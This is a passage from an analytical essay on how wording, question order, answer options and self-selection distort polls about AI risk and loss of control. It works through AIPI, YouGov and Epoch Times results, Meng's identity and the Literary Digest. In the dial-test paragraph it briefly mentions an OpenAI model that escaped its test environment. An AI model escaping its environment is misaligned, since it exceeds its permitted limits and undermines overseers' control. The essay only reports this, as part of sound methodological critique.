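The statement about regulation that slows AI down is also double-barrelled, meaning that it covers two issues but allows only one answer. Some people may agree with it because they want regulation and will put up with the delay, while others may agree because they want the delay and don't care how it comes about.

Adding a second clause to a question can also lower the share of people who agree. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* raises the possibility that people who reject the comparison with nuclear war would still support action to reduce the risk. A poll on the whole sentence would count them as opponents.

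*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports four small polls in which AI Impacts asked about 570 Americans how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity "go extinct or be substantially disempowered". A respondent who expects machines to take over most decisions without killing anyone should give a high probability. A journalist who reported the average as the public's estimate of the chance of extinction would misrepresent that person's answer.

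### "Could", "likely" and "somewhat"

People can agree that AI "could" escape control without believing that it "is likely to." The average probability that AI Impacts collected was 24%, but the median was 11%. Someone who puts the chance at 11% can honestly say both that AI could disempower humanity and that it probably won't, so the choice of phrase would determine how a large part of that sample answered.

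People also use "likely" loosely. In April 2023 YouGov asked 1,000 American adult citizens about nine possible causes of human extinction, and 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to end the human race. The figure was 70% for nuclear weapons and 62% for an act of God. However, only 51% thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end from any cause within the next thousand years. Unless many respondents expected nuclear weapons to end the human race more than a thousand years from now, "somewhat likely" must have meant little more to them than "conceivable". That may be one reason why only 27% of voters said yes when The Argument asked in 2026 whether extinction from AI was likely.

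Including "somewhat" answers also has a large effect on questions about concern. In the same YouGov poll, 18% were very concerned that AI would end the human race and 28% were somewhat concerned. Together they make 46%, about two and a half times the share who were very concerned. Quinnipiac's 73% combines the same two answers.

Naming a cause raises concern too. YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race before mentioning any particular danger, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the questionnaire, 66% were at least somewhat concerned that nuclear weapons would cause it. Anyone worried about extinction by nuclear weapons is worried about extinction, so if people had answered consistently, the second figure would not have exceeded the first. For AI the difference was only 3 points (46% against 43%), but it means a question about one named danger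 doesn't measure how much people were already thinking about that danger.

The number of dangers that respondents may name matters even more. Rethink Priorities asked Americans in April 2023 for the single most likely cause of extinction, and 4% picked AI. In YouGov's survey of several Western countries, which allowed three choices, between 9% and 16% picked it. When people rated each danger separately, as in the poll of April 2023, 44% called AI at least somewhat likely to end humanity. Only this last figure includes people who take the possibility seriously but think other dangers are more likely.

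The time horizon in a question also affects the answers. Eighteen percent of Americans told YouGov that the human race was at least somewhat likely to end in the next decade, and 51% said the same of the next millennium. Many questions about AI set no limit, or use words such as "eventually", so a person who expects trouble in several centuries gives the same answer as one who expects it within a few years. The horizon also affects comparisons between groups. Thirty percent of adults under 30 thought humanity was likely to end within a decade, compared with 13% of those aged 65 or over, and the gap was narrower for longer periods.

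### The answers on offer

A survey by Anthis and colleagues shows how leaving out a "don't know" option can change the result, although it concerns sentience (the capacity for good and bad experiences) and not control. In the spring of 2023 they asked 1,169 adults whether AI could ever be sentient, and 38.2% said it could, 23.8% said it could not and 38.0% were not sure. The same people also had to guess how many years it would take, and could answer "already" or "never" but not "not sure". Only 10.0% chose "never". The share who treated sentient AI as possible thus rose from 38% to 90%, mostly because people who were unsure could no longer say so.

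Even when a pollster offers a "not sure" option, someone reporting the result can leave out the people who chose it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) shows that in February and March 2026, 52% of adults wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, 15% preferred the states and 33% were not sure. A writer who counted only those with an opinion could report that 78% favored the federal government.

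Questions that force people to choose between two feelings cause a related problem. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, by Lau and Nugroho, describes 48 test interviews that Gallup held in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom in late 2025. The interviewers asked whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried. Many refused to choose, including an Indian woman who said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Gallup replaced the question with separate yes/no questions about each feeling.

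The answer format also affects the probabilities people give. Some of AI Impacts' respondents typed a number, some moved a slider and some clicked a button for a range, and those with buttons gave substantially lower probabilities. AI Impacts suspects that the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1 to 5%" made small numbers look more acceptable. A blank box doesn't suggest small numbers, so someone who has never thought in such small percentages may write 10 or 20.

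### What comes before the question

Pollsters worry that earlier questions will affect answers to later ones. In its first poll, in April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about AI causing human extinction, directly after a question that quoted the March 2023 open letter on AI's "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics objected, so in its second poll YouGov moved the question about the letter later, listed eight other dangers and let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible, which 10% did. The share who were at least somewhat concerned was 46% in both polls. This is good evidence that the question order did not produce the first figure, although YouGov made several changes at once and some of their effects may have cancelled out.

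The second poll also contained a real split-sample experiment. YouGov gave each third of the sample a different question about a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development:

- With no arguments, 57% supported a pause and 22% opposed it.
- With the letter's argument for a pause, 61% supported it and 19% opposed it.
- With that argument and the critics' reply, 60% supported it and 20% opposed it.

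YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. But each group had only about 333 members, so chance alone could produce a difference of nearly 8 points between two of them. The experiment rules out a very large effect and can't detect one of 4 or 5 points. (The first poll, with the same wording as the second group's, had found 69% in favour. That drop of 8 points is twice the largest gap in the experiment, and may reflect the fading of the news about the letter.)

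Anthis and colleagues also wrote a version with only the critics' argument. Support for a pause was 65.9%, compared with 69.1% for the version with the letter's argument. The same people may have answered both versions, which would encourage consistent replies, but one sentence of argument still doesn't seem to change many minds about a pause.

Longer arguments have given mixed results. AI Impacts asked people for a probability of extinction or disempowerment, showed them an argument that AI is dangerous and asked again. In its first poll, a list of counterarguments followed the argument, and 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. In the main poll, which left out the counterarguments, 20% of respondents raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. One of the arguments was a dummy about AI's contribution to making music, and respondents rated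 it among the most compelling. AI Impacts calls the project small and scrappy, and the dummy's high rating is a reason to suspect that some of the changes were noise.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) report an experiment they ran between January and May 2026. They randomly assigned 815 Americans to reading material and questioned them before and after they read it. Most read neutral articles, written either in language that describes AI as though it were a person ("how they think") or in language that avoids this. The wording had little or no effect on nearly all the opinions measured, including agreement with statements such as "humans may no longer be able to turn them off." Pollsters who write that AI "decides" something therefore probably don't bias the answers much.

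Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The result on fear of losing control was inconclusive because Hou and colleagues used different statements about control before and after the reading. If the second set was harder to agree with, it could have hidden a rise in fear. If these results are right, they suggest that several pages of warnings can change some answers within an hour, so it is plausible that a long preamble in a poll has a similar but smaller effect.

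Some sponsors study these effects to use them. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in July and August 2026, whose members turned a dial to show their reactions to messages about AI risk. The most persuasive sequence began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, continued with the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, and ended with future catastrophes. A questionnaire that raised the same subjects in the same order before asking about guardrails would probably find more support for guardrails.

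Critics of AI polls often object to the wording of the questions. In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, accused the firm Blue Rose Research of using leading questions and false choices. It pointed to the last slide of Blue Rose's report, which shows that the aim was to find the rhetoric about AI that most increases support for Democrats. ITIF still granted that the public's anxieties are real. Polls from both supporters and opponents of SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, drew similar complaints.

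A more radical objection is that even a neutrally worded question about extinction can influence respondents, because asking it implies that extinction is worth asking about. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in an AI Impacts survey of researchers for this reason. YouGov's second poll partly undercuts the objection, since respondents who were given the option to call extinction by AI impossible were no less concerned than those in the first poll.

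### The AI Policy Institute's survey of June 2026

AIPI's survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026 has most of these features, and its questionnaire is published, so they can be examined together. For the best-known result, AIPI asked whether people agreed or disagreed with a two-sentence statement that, as AI becomes more powerful, there is "a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that "Congress should ensure this risk is addressed." Eighty-four percent agreed, 7% disagreed and 10% were not sure. Agreement was 87% among Democrats and 82% among both Republicans and independents.

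The item is double-barrelled because it combines two questions, whether the risk is serious and whether Congress should act. A voter who believes both will agree, and one who believes neither will disagree. But a voter who considers the risk small and would still like Congress to look into it has no accurate answer, and neither does one who fears losing control of AI but doesn't trust Congress to deal with it. The word "serious" is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the risk is probable or that it would be terrible if it happened.

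The questions before it were not neutral either. If respondents saw the questions in the published order, they had just answered six about safety testing and oversight, in which AIPI twice listed cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks as possible dangers. Most of those questions also gave opposing arguments, about red tape and slower innovation. In a seventh, AIPI asked whether AI would become a more important political issue, and 74% thought so. The statement about losing control came next, without any opposing argument, followed by two more agree/disagree statements. Eighty-two percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it, and 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". Agreeing with any of the three statements expresses concern about control. AIPI included no reversed statement,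 such as one saying that people will be able to stay in control. A majority agreed with that statement when Anthis and colleagues tried it in 2023.

So the 84% does not measure how many voters believe that there is a serious risk of losing control. It does show that very few voters of any party reject the idea when it comes with a call for Congress to deal with it, and a member of Congress may find that useful to know. To measure the beliefs separately, a pollster could ask three questions, ahead of any others about AI's dangers:

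1. How likely or unlikely is it that people will lose control of advanced AI systems in the next 20 years? (Very likely, somewhat likely, somewhat unlikely, very unlikely, don't know.)
2. If that happened, how much harm would it do? (None, a little, a lot, a catastrophe, don't know.)
3. Who, if anyone, should do the most about it? (Congress, the states, AI companies, someone else, nobody, don't know. The pollster would rotate the named bodies.)

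Other questions in the same survey suggest how much the format matters. On eight policy questions, AIPI presented the case for and against before asking for an opinion. Support ranged from 55% to 71% and opposition from 13% to 26%. Support was lowest for shared international safety standards, in a question that named loss of human control among the risks. Average support was about 20 points lower than for the three statements, but the proposals also differ from the statements in substance, so the gap does not measure the effect of wording alone. It is consistent with people agreeing more readily with a statement when no opposing argument is given.

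AIPI also asked likely voters to choose between no regulation, guardrails and a ban, two at a time. The guardrails were mandatory safety measures for the most advanced models, including measures to stop AI from evading human control. The ban would make it illegal, for the time being, to build systems more powerful than today's.

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
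| No regulation or guardrails | 8% | 78% | 14% |
| No regulation or a ban | 17% | 63% | 19% |
| A ban or guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |

Only 21% of voters prefer a ban on more powerful AI when they can choose guardrails instead (bottom row). Someone who saw only the middle row could write that 63% want a ban. Most people evidently want some restraint and will accept a ban if the alternative is no restraint at all.

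These choices are better evidence than the agree/disagree statements because a respondent can't simply say yes, but their wording is still biased. "No regulation" comes with the explanation that users alone would bear responsibility for illegal activity, which few people would find attractive, while the description of guardrails mentions bioweapons. Elsewhere in the survey, AIPI offered a milder alternative, "light-touch oversight", in which the government relies mostly on companies' own tests. It drew 20% support, more than twice as much as "no regulation", but 68% still preferred a formal safety review.

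### What people picture when they read "AI"

Careful wording does little if respondents have different things in mind. For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven asked 500 American adults on October 30, 2025 whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Half agreed and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked what they had pictured. Most had thought of tools such as ChatGPT, and others of virtual assistants, search algorithms, fitness trackers or medical devices. Some had imagined something abstract or futuristic that they had never used.

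Respondents were more sceptical of AI if they had considered its effects on society. Among people who thought only of its effects on individuals, 62% saw more benefits than drawbacks and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% of the sample who considered at least some effects on society, 31% saw more benefits and 39% disagreed. They mainly raised concerns about jobs, privacy, the distribution of the gains and misinformation.

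Second Raven concludes that the answers depended entirely on what people were thinking about, but its design cannot show this because it did not assign anyone to think about society. People who already disliked AI may have been more likely to mention its social effects, or may have cited them afterwards to justify an answer. The gap between 62% and 31% is far too large to be due to chance, but the lead of 39% over 31% within a group of about 180 people could be. An experiment could settle whether people's focus changes their answers by asking a random half about "AI tools that you use" and the other half about "AI's effects on society".

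Lau and Nugroho found that people generally took "AI" to mean chatbots, and that an abstract definition confused them more than it helped. This matters for polls on losing control, because a respondent who pictures a chatbot that writes emails may find the idea of it escaping human control silly, while one who pictures a fleet of autonomous agents may not. Pollsters rarely find out what respondents pictured, since most do not test their questions on members of the public first. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 research papers based on public surveys about AI and found that 38 had no participant feedback at the design stage.

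Open questions avoid suggesting answers to people. For Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), 1,087 American adults recorded spoken answers about their views on AI in March and April. The most common worries were a lack of regulation, job loss and misinformation, and a few people remarked that even the builders of AI don't seem to feel in control. Large majorities can therefore express concern about loss of control when a pollster brings it up, although few raise it themselves. Open questions have their own bias, however, because people mention what comes to mind first and leave out other worries.

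### Majorities that survive rewording

Pollsters who find large majorities can reasonably answer complaints about wording by noting that no single wording can have produced a result that appears under many different wordings, from sponsors with different interests. If acquiescence accounted for 10 points of AIPI's 84%, and all those respondents really disagreed, the true result would be 74% to 17%. For the true result to be a tie, the wording would have to have moved about 38 of every 100 respondents from one side to the other, far more than Krosnick's estimate allows.

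Support for safety rules stays high across differently worded questions. When AIPI offered a choice between guardrails and no regulation, 78% chose guardrails, and 71% supported a bill requiring safety tests after reading the argument that it would slow innovation. Quinnipiac, which has no stake in the outcome, found that 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. These results could still share a bias, because most of the questions remind people of a danger before asking about a remedy. But the reminder would need an extremely large effect to produce majorities of this size, and there is no sign of such an effect in the experiments by YouGov and by Hou and colleagues.

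The evidence that wording changes the result is weaker for questions about a pause. In the spring and summer of 2023, support ranged from 51% in Rethink Priorities' poll to 69% in YouGov's first, and every pollster found a majority regardless of which side's argument came with the question. Support was therefore fairly stable across phrasings, but it is much lower when people can choose to slow down instead, as in Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, where 30% supported stopping.

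Polls have not found a stable majority of Americans who believe AI will probably end humanity. The share was 27% when pollsters asked if extinction was "likely", 44% when they offered "somewhat likely" as an answer, and 48% when they asked whether people agreed with a statement. All three figures show that many people take the possibility seriously, but they differ too much for any one to serve as the share of Americans who expect it.

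## What goes wrong when respondents choose themselves

Even a well-worded question gives a misleading percentage if the people who answer it differ from the people who don't. Pollsters who draw a random sample have this problem too, because many people they contact refuse. The problem is usually worse in an open poll, such as a newspaper's reader survey.

### The Epoch Times survey of May 2026

The Epoch Times, an American newspaper, surveyed its readers about AI by email and social media on May 6 and 7, 2026, and received 1,063 responses. *Epoch Survey Reveals Growing Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 69% disagreed that humans will be able to keep control of increasingly advanced AI systems, about 11% agreed, and 20% were neutral or not sure. Most respondents (88%) agreed that AI development is advancing faster than our ability to control it. Most also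 expected advanced AI to produce other AI systems beyond direct human control (73%) and to develop objectives that humans had not specified (76%).

The figures are tempting to quote because few national pollsters have asked about loss of control so directly. The main problem is how people got into the sample. They had to follow the newspaper, or at least come across its survey, and then take the trouble to answer. The agree/disagree wording is a lesser problem, since a habit of agreeing with statements would have raised the 88% but lowered the 69%.

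The paper's readers are not representative of the country. MediaPost's *Epoch Buzz* reports that the paper has more than a million paid subscribers and about 9 million Facebook followers, takes strongly anti-Communist positions and is associated with Falun Gong, a religious group banned in China. AllSides' *The Epoch Times*, a political bias rating, places the paper's online news at "Lean Right". It isn't obvious which way this skews the result. In Politico's poll, people on the right were somewhat less likely than people on the left to see at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, so politics alone might make these readers less worried than other Americans. But they may differ in many other ways too. In an earlier reader survey, described in Wilson's *Is AI Friend or Foe?* (2025), 88% did not trust AI systems to respect basic moral boundaries without close human oversight,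 and 95% thought governments and regulators were unprepared for the risks of advanced AI.

Even if every response came from a paid subscriber, only about one subscriber in a thousand answered the survey. A survey about AI probably appeals most to people who already have something to say about it, and someone who uses a chatbot for recipes without thinking much about AI has little reason to click. Worried readers can also share the link on social media with worried friends who don't read the paper.

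Pointer's article opens with the claim that concern about AI "has grown nationally in recent years" and turns to the readers' answers two paragraphs later. The phrase "growing concerns" appears in the headline, but the article gives no earlier figure for comparison. Pointer does attribute the percentages to "readers", "respondents" or "those polled", never to Americans, and she gives the dates, the method and the number of responses in the last sentence. She also rightly omits a margin of error, because the usual formula would give 3 points, a meaningless figure for a self-selected sample. Still, someone who reads only the opening and the percentages could easily conclude that 69% of the country expects to lose control of AI.

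### How far off the 69% could be

A simple model shows how much self-selection could matter. Suppose that a share *t* of American adults hold a view, and that they are *r* times as likely as everyone else to end up in the sample. The share of the sample that holds the view is then

observed share = r × t / (r × t + 1 − t)

and solving for *t* gives

t = observed share / (observed share + r × (1 − observed share))

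If the observed share is 69% and *r* is 2, the true share is 0.69 / (0.69 + 2 × 0.31), or about 53%. The table gives the true share for both of the survey's main results.

| How many times as likely holders of the view are to be in the sample (r) | True share if 69% of the sample hold it | True share if 88% of the sample hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 88% |
| 2 | 53% | 79% |
| 3 | 43% | 71% |
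| 4 | 36% | 65% |

An *r* of 3 can result from two smaller differences, one in who follows the Epoch Times and one in which followers answer the survey, because the two multiply. If people who expect to lose control of AI were one and a half times as likely as others to follow the paper and, among its followers, twice as likely as others to answer, *r* would be 3.

We can also use the model to see which conclusions are fragile. An *r* of about 2.2 is enough to turn the 69% into an even split, whereas the 88% would stay above half until *r* passed 7. At an *r* of 4, 36% would doubt that humans will keep control, which is still more than the 23% who would expect them to, with the rest undecided. The bias can also run the other way. On a website for AI enthusiasts, worried people might be a third as likely to answer as everyone else. In that case, the true figure behind an observed 69% would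 be 87%.

Nobody knows what *r* was in this survey, and outside polls don't settle it. YouGov and Yahoo found in October 2025 that 63% of adults thought AI would probably become too advanced to control. If that question measured the same opinion, *r* was only about 1.3 and the readers' 69% was nearly right. But 57% of the adults whom Anthis and colleagues surveyed in 2023 agreed that humanity would be able to control powerful AI, compared with 11% of the Epoch Times sample. Self-selection alone could explain that gap only if people who did not agree were about 11 times as likely to take part as people who did. Three years of news and different wording presumably explain some of it. A proper estimate of *r* would require a national poll with the same wording and about the same date.

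### Meng's identity

The Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out a formula for the error that covers every kind of sample. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows that the difference between a sample's average and the population's average is always

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here *f* is the share of the population that answered, and σ is the standard deviation of opinion. For a view that people either hold or don't, σ is at most 0.5, when half the population holds it. ρ is the correlation across the whole population between answering and holding the view. If people who hold the view are more likely to answer, ρ is positive and the sample overstates their share.

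To prove the formula, let *R* be 1 for adults who answered and 0 for everyone else, and let *G* be 1 for adults who hold the view and 0 for the rest. The average of *R* is *f*, so the share of the sample holding the view is the population average of *R* × *G* divided by *f*. Subtracting the population average of *G* leaves the covariance of *R* and *G*, divided by *f*. That covariance is the correlation between *R* and *G* multiplied by their standard deviations, which are √(f × (1 − f)) and σ. Dividing √(f × (1 − f)) by *f* gives the middle term of the formula. The proof doesn't depend on how people got into the sample, so the identity is exact for both random samples and open polls, provided people answered truthfully.

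The Epoch Times sample was 1,063 out of about 267 million American adults, so *f* is about 0.000004 and the middle term is about 501. If σ is 0.5 and ρ is 0.001, then

error = 0.001 × 501 × 0.5 ≈ 0.25

or 25 percentage points. A random sample of *n* people has a typical chance error of σ/√n, and this equals 0.25 when *n* is 4. With that correlation, the 1,063 responses would be as uninformative as a random sample of four people.

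A correlation of 0.001 is large for a poll that reaches so little of the population. If half the country held the view and every respondent did, ρ would be only 0.002. In the simpler model, a ρ of 0.001 corresponds to an *r* of a little under 3. Like that model, the identity translates a plausible amount of self-selection into an error. It doesn't prove that the Epoch Times result is 25 points off, because someone still has to judge how much self-selection there was.

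The identity also explains why random sampling works. Random selection makes ρ average zero and keeps its typical size near 1/√N, where *N* is the population. For American adults, that is about 0.00006. A random sample of 1,063 people therefore has a typical error of about 1.5 points. Meng compares this to tasting soup, where a spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if the cook has stirred it. If the sampling is not random, *N* no longer cancels out, and the error for a given ρ and number of respondents grows with the square root of the population.

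### Why more responses don't help

If the Epoch Times had received 100,000 responses and *r* had been 3, the true share behind an observed 69% would still be 43%, an error of 26 points. But the margin of error, which is calculated only from the number of responses, would shrink from 3 points to 0.3. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." In his main example, the 2016 presidential election, a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and saying so in a survey was enough to make 2.3 million responses no more accurate than a random sample of about 400.

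The best-known case is the Literary Digest, an American magazine that had predicted the winner of every presidential election from 1916 to 1932. In 1936 it mailed about 10 million ballots and got back nearly 2.4 million. History Matters, an American history website, reproduces the final count of 1,293,669 for the Republican, Alfred Landon, and 972,897 for President Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt therefore had 42.9% of the two-candidate vote in the poll. In the election he won 62.5% of the two-candidate vote and carried every state except Maine and Vermont.

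The pollster George Gallup blamed the magazine's mailing list, which came largely from telephone directories and car registrations and so favoured the well-off. Many textbooks repeat his explanation. Lusinchi (2012), in *“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, tested it with a May 1937 survey by Gallup's organisation, which asked people whether they had received one of the magazine's ballots and returned it. In the weighted results, about 54% of people who owned a car or a telephone had voted for Roosevelt. Lusinchi estimates that 56.6% of everyone on the mailing list supported Roosevelt, so the magazine would have named the right winner if they had all replied.

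Nearly a third of Landon's supporters sent their ballots back, compared with about a fifth of Roosevelt's, so *r* is about 1.7. With that *r*, the 43.4% of the mailing list who supported Landon become 57% of the replies, which matches the magazine's count. Lusinchi attributes 13.7 of the 19.6 points of error to who replied and 5.9 to the mailing list. He thinks opponents of Roosevelt's New Deal used the ballot to vent their anger. Landon's supporters replied more often in almost every group he examined, including people with neither a car nor a telephone.

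It is uncertain how much of the error came from the list and how much from non-response. In the 1937 survey, 64% of the people who had received a ballot claimed to have returned it, but the real figure was 24%, and Lusinchi had to make some strong assumptions to correct for this. In 1988 the political scientist Peverill Squire made a rough calculation from the same survey without that correction, and attributed 11 points to the list and 7 to non-response. Lusinchi and Squire agree that Roosevelt would have come out ahead if everyone had replied.

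A more recent case is clearer because the true answer was on record. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021), by Bradley and colleagues, compared surveys about COVID-19 vaccination with official counts. One survey, conducted through Facebook, had about 250,000 responses a week. By the end of May 2021, it put the share of adults with at least one dose at 70%, when the official figure was 53% (Harvard Gazette, *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say*, 2021). That 17-point error is roughly what one would expect from a random sample of nine people. The US Census Bureau's survey, with about 75,000 responses a week, was 14 points too high, while a survey with only about 1,000 responses tracked the official figure well.

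The organisers of the two large surveys decided whom to invite, so neither was an open poll. The people invited could still decline, and vaccinated people were apparently more willing to answer. In an open poll on social media, anyone can vote, and the sample also depends on who follows the person asking. *Meng’s Big Data Paradox and the Recent Twitter Poll* discusses this problem.

Small surveys can also be inaccurate. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that in India in mid-2021, a Facebook-based survey with a median of 25,000 responses was off by 37 points on average, while a survey with a median of 2,700 was off by 14. The smaller survey was much more accurate, but its estimates were still poor.

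The size and direction of the bias can also change over time. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official vaccination rates. Most of the surveys overestimated the rate, but seven of the eight that began in the first half of 2021 underestimated it. The median error was 9.8 points. A newspaper therefore couldn't safely correct this year's reader survey by subtracting last year's error, even if it knew that error.

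### When weighting repairs the bias

Weighting removes the bias if, within each group the pollster weights, people who hold the view are as likely to answer as people who don't. In an invented population that is half older and half younger people, 60% of the older people and 40% of the younger people fear losing control of AI, so the true share is 50%.

| Who is more likely to answer | Raw result | Weighted by age | True share |
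|---|---|---|---|
| Older people, three times as likely, whatever they think of AI | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| People who fear losing control, twice as likely, whatever their age | 67% | 66% | 50% |

Weighting by age gives exactly the right result when age alone affects who answers, but it removes 1 point of a 17-point error when fear itself does. In the second case, the weighted sample looks representative because it has the correct number of older and younger people, but both groups contain too many frightened people.

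The Literary Digest poll falls somewhere between these cases. The magazine didn't collect its respondents' age or income, but it did ask how they had voted in 1932. In a 2017 article, the statisticians Sharon Lohr and J. Michael Brick used those answers to weight the 1936 results, and found that the poll would then have predicted a majority of electoral votes for Roosevelt. In a worked exercise from Runestone Academy, which publishes online textbooks, this weighting raises his share of the two-party vote from 42.9% to 49.7%, and weighting state by state gives him 276 electoral votes, enough to win. He actually received 523. Weighting therefore predicted the right winner but removed only about a third of the error in his share of the vote. It could have removed the rest only if people who voted the same way in 1932 had been equally likely to reply whichever candidate they now preferred. They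 probably weren't, since a former Roosevelt voter who had turned against him had more reason to send in a ballot than one who was content.

The statistician Andrew Gelman draws an encouraging lesson from this in *The Xbox before its time* (2021). He quotes Lohr and Brick's remark that the magazine's 24% response rate is much higher than that of many polls today, and adds that no poll of human beings is a true probability sample if non-response counts as part of the sampling. So pollsters should adjust their flawed samples as well as they can and be honest about the errors that remain. This is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses every open poll and trusts every random one. But open polls often lack the information needed for adjustment, and adjustment can fail even when the information is available. In Bradley and colleagues' study, weighting on race and education did not correct the vaccine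 estimates.

Pointer mentions no weighting of the Epoch Times responses. If the survey had collected age, education and 2024 vote, weighting could have corrected for having too many older people or Trump voters, but not for worried Trump voters being readier to answer than unworried ones of the same age and education. Weighting also can't make up for people who are missing altogether. If only a handful of Kamala Harris's voters had answered, they would have had to represent tens of millions of others, and a Harris voter who follows the Epoch Times is unlikely to be typical.

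### The audience at a Harvard book talk

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, moderated the discussion and raised counterarguments. About 180 people came. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after.

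People who give up an evening to hear about a book with that title are a strongly self-selected group. Their answers to one question show this, because other pollsters had used exactly the same wording. The question was whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93% of the audience members in the analysis agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in a YouGov poll in July 2023 and about 40% of the Harvard undergraduates who answered a student survey in 2024. The wording can't explain those differences, although the dates might explain part of them. If 70% was still right for voters in 2026, people who agreed with the statement were nearly six times as likely as others to end up in this sample.

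The survey is therefore useless as a measure of public opinion, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection. But they compared each person's answers after the talk with the same person's answers before it, and for that comparison it doesn't matter that the audience arrived worried. They could match 89 people. On average, these people put the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, at 50.5% beforehand and 56.9% afterwards. Twenty-nine raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same. (The median rose from about 50% to about 70%, which makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the middle person moved up by one.)

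The change was largest among the 15 people who had heard little about the subject. Nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it, but ten people are too few to show that experts react differently.

The two surveys show only that estimates rose over the evening among people who chose to come. The rise was more consistent than in AI Impacts' main poll, where the people who raised their estimate only slightly outnumbered those who lowered it. Some of the rise could still be politeness towards the speaker, though the polling was anonymous, and there was no comparison group that heard a different talk. The analysis excluded 64 people who answered only one of the two surveys. The results also don't show how the talk would have affected people who would never have gone to it.

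### Surveys of a company's own users

AI companies can reach far more people than a newspaper. In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with an account for its chatbot Claude to be interviewed by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. If they were a random sample, the margin of error would be about a third of a percentage point.

In the interviews for Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, users first described what they hoped for from AI, and then said whether it could develop in ways contrary to that vision or to their values. The interviewer did not ask a set question about losing control of AI. Claude sorted the answers into categories, and one answer could fall into several. People raised existential risk, a category that includes AI becoming uncontrollable as well as human extinction, in 6.7% of interviews. They raised a loss of human autonomy,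 such as AI making decisions without oversight or people becoming passive, in 21.9%. The most common worry was unreliability, at 26.7%, and about 11% of users had no concerns.

The 6.7% counts users who brought up losing control of AI on their own, and many others might have said yes if the interviewer had asked. Comparing it with the Epoch Times' 69% therefore can't show that people who know AI well hardly fear losing control of it. Respondents also selected themselves twice, by using Claude and by accepting the invitation. Anthropic warns that these were active users who already found AI valuable, and that asking about hopes first may have made the answers more positive.

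A separate survey gives some idea of how a sample of AI users might be skewed. In November and December 2025, YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans from its opt-in panel for Anthropic, including people who didn't use AI. Anthropic (2026) reports that the 6% who used AI every day both at work and in private were less worried than the general public about all 20 harms listed. On job loss, the most common fear, 54% of people who used AI at work every day were worried, compared with 70% of those who didn't use AI at all. A company that surveyed only its most devoted users would probably understate the public's worries, and a newspaper that surveyed its sceptical readers would probably overstate them.

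This broader survey comes closer to asking about loss of control, since its list of harms included AI "going rogue". Respondents picked criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than that. Quinnipiac and CBS News likewise found that more Americans worry about misuse than about AI acting on its own.

### What open polls are good for

An open poll can tell an organisation what its most engaged followers think. The Epoch Times can use that to decide what to write about, and a campaign group might want to know which risk its supporters would volunteer to work on. For these purposes, it can even help that indifferent people don't answer.

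Open polls are also a cheap way to collect reasons, and even one comment from an unrepresentative respondent can suggest a new survey question. In the Epoch Times survey of November 2025, several readers objected to AI on moral or religious grounds, and one called it "spiritually void". Pollsters rarely include such objections in their lists of possible harms, and they might learn something by adding them to a questionnaire for a random sample. Another reader wrote, "My biggest concern is not being able to control it." That could refer to humanity losing control of AI or to one person's wish to keep AI out of their own life, and a pollster could write two questions to separate these concerns.

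The percentages can also be informative if they go against the sample's probable bias. Wilson reports that 41% of those readers thought AI tools were genuinely improving productivity in everyday work, while 39% did not. If sceptics were more likely than others to answer, the share of all the paper's readers who saw an improvement was probably higher than 41%. This argument depends on guessing the direction of the bias correctly, but not on knowing its size.

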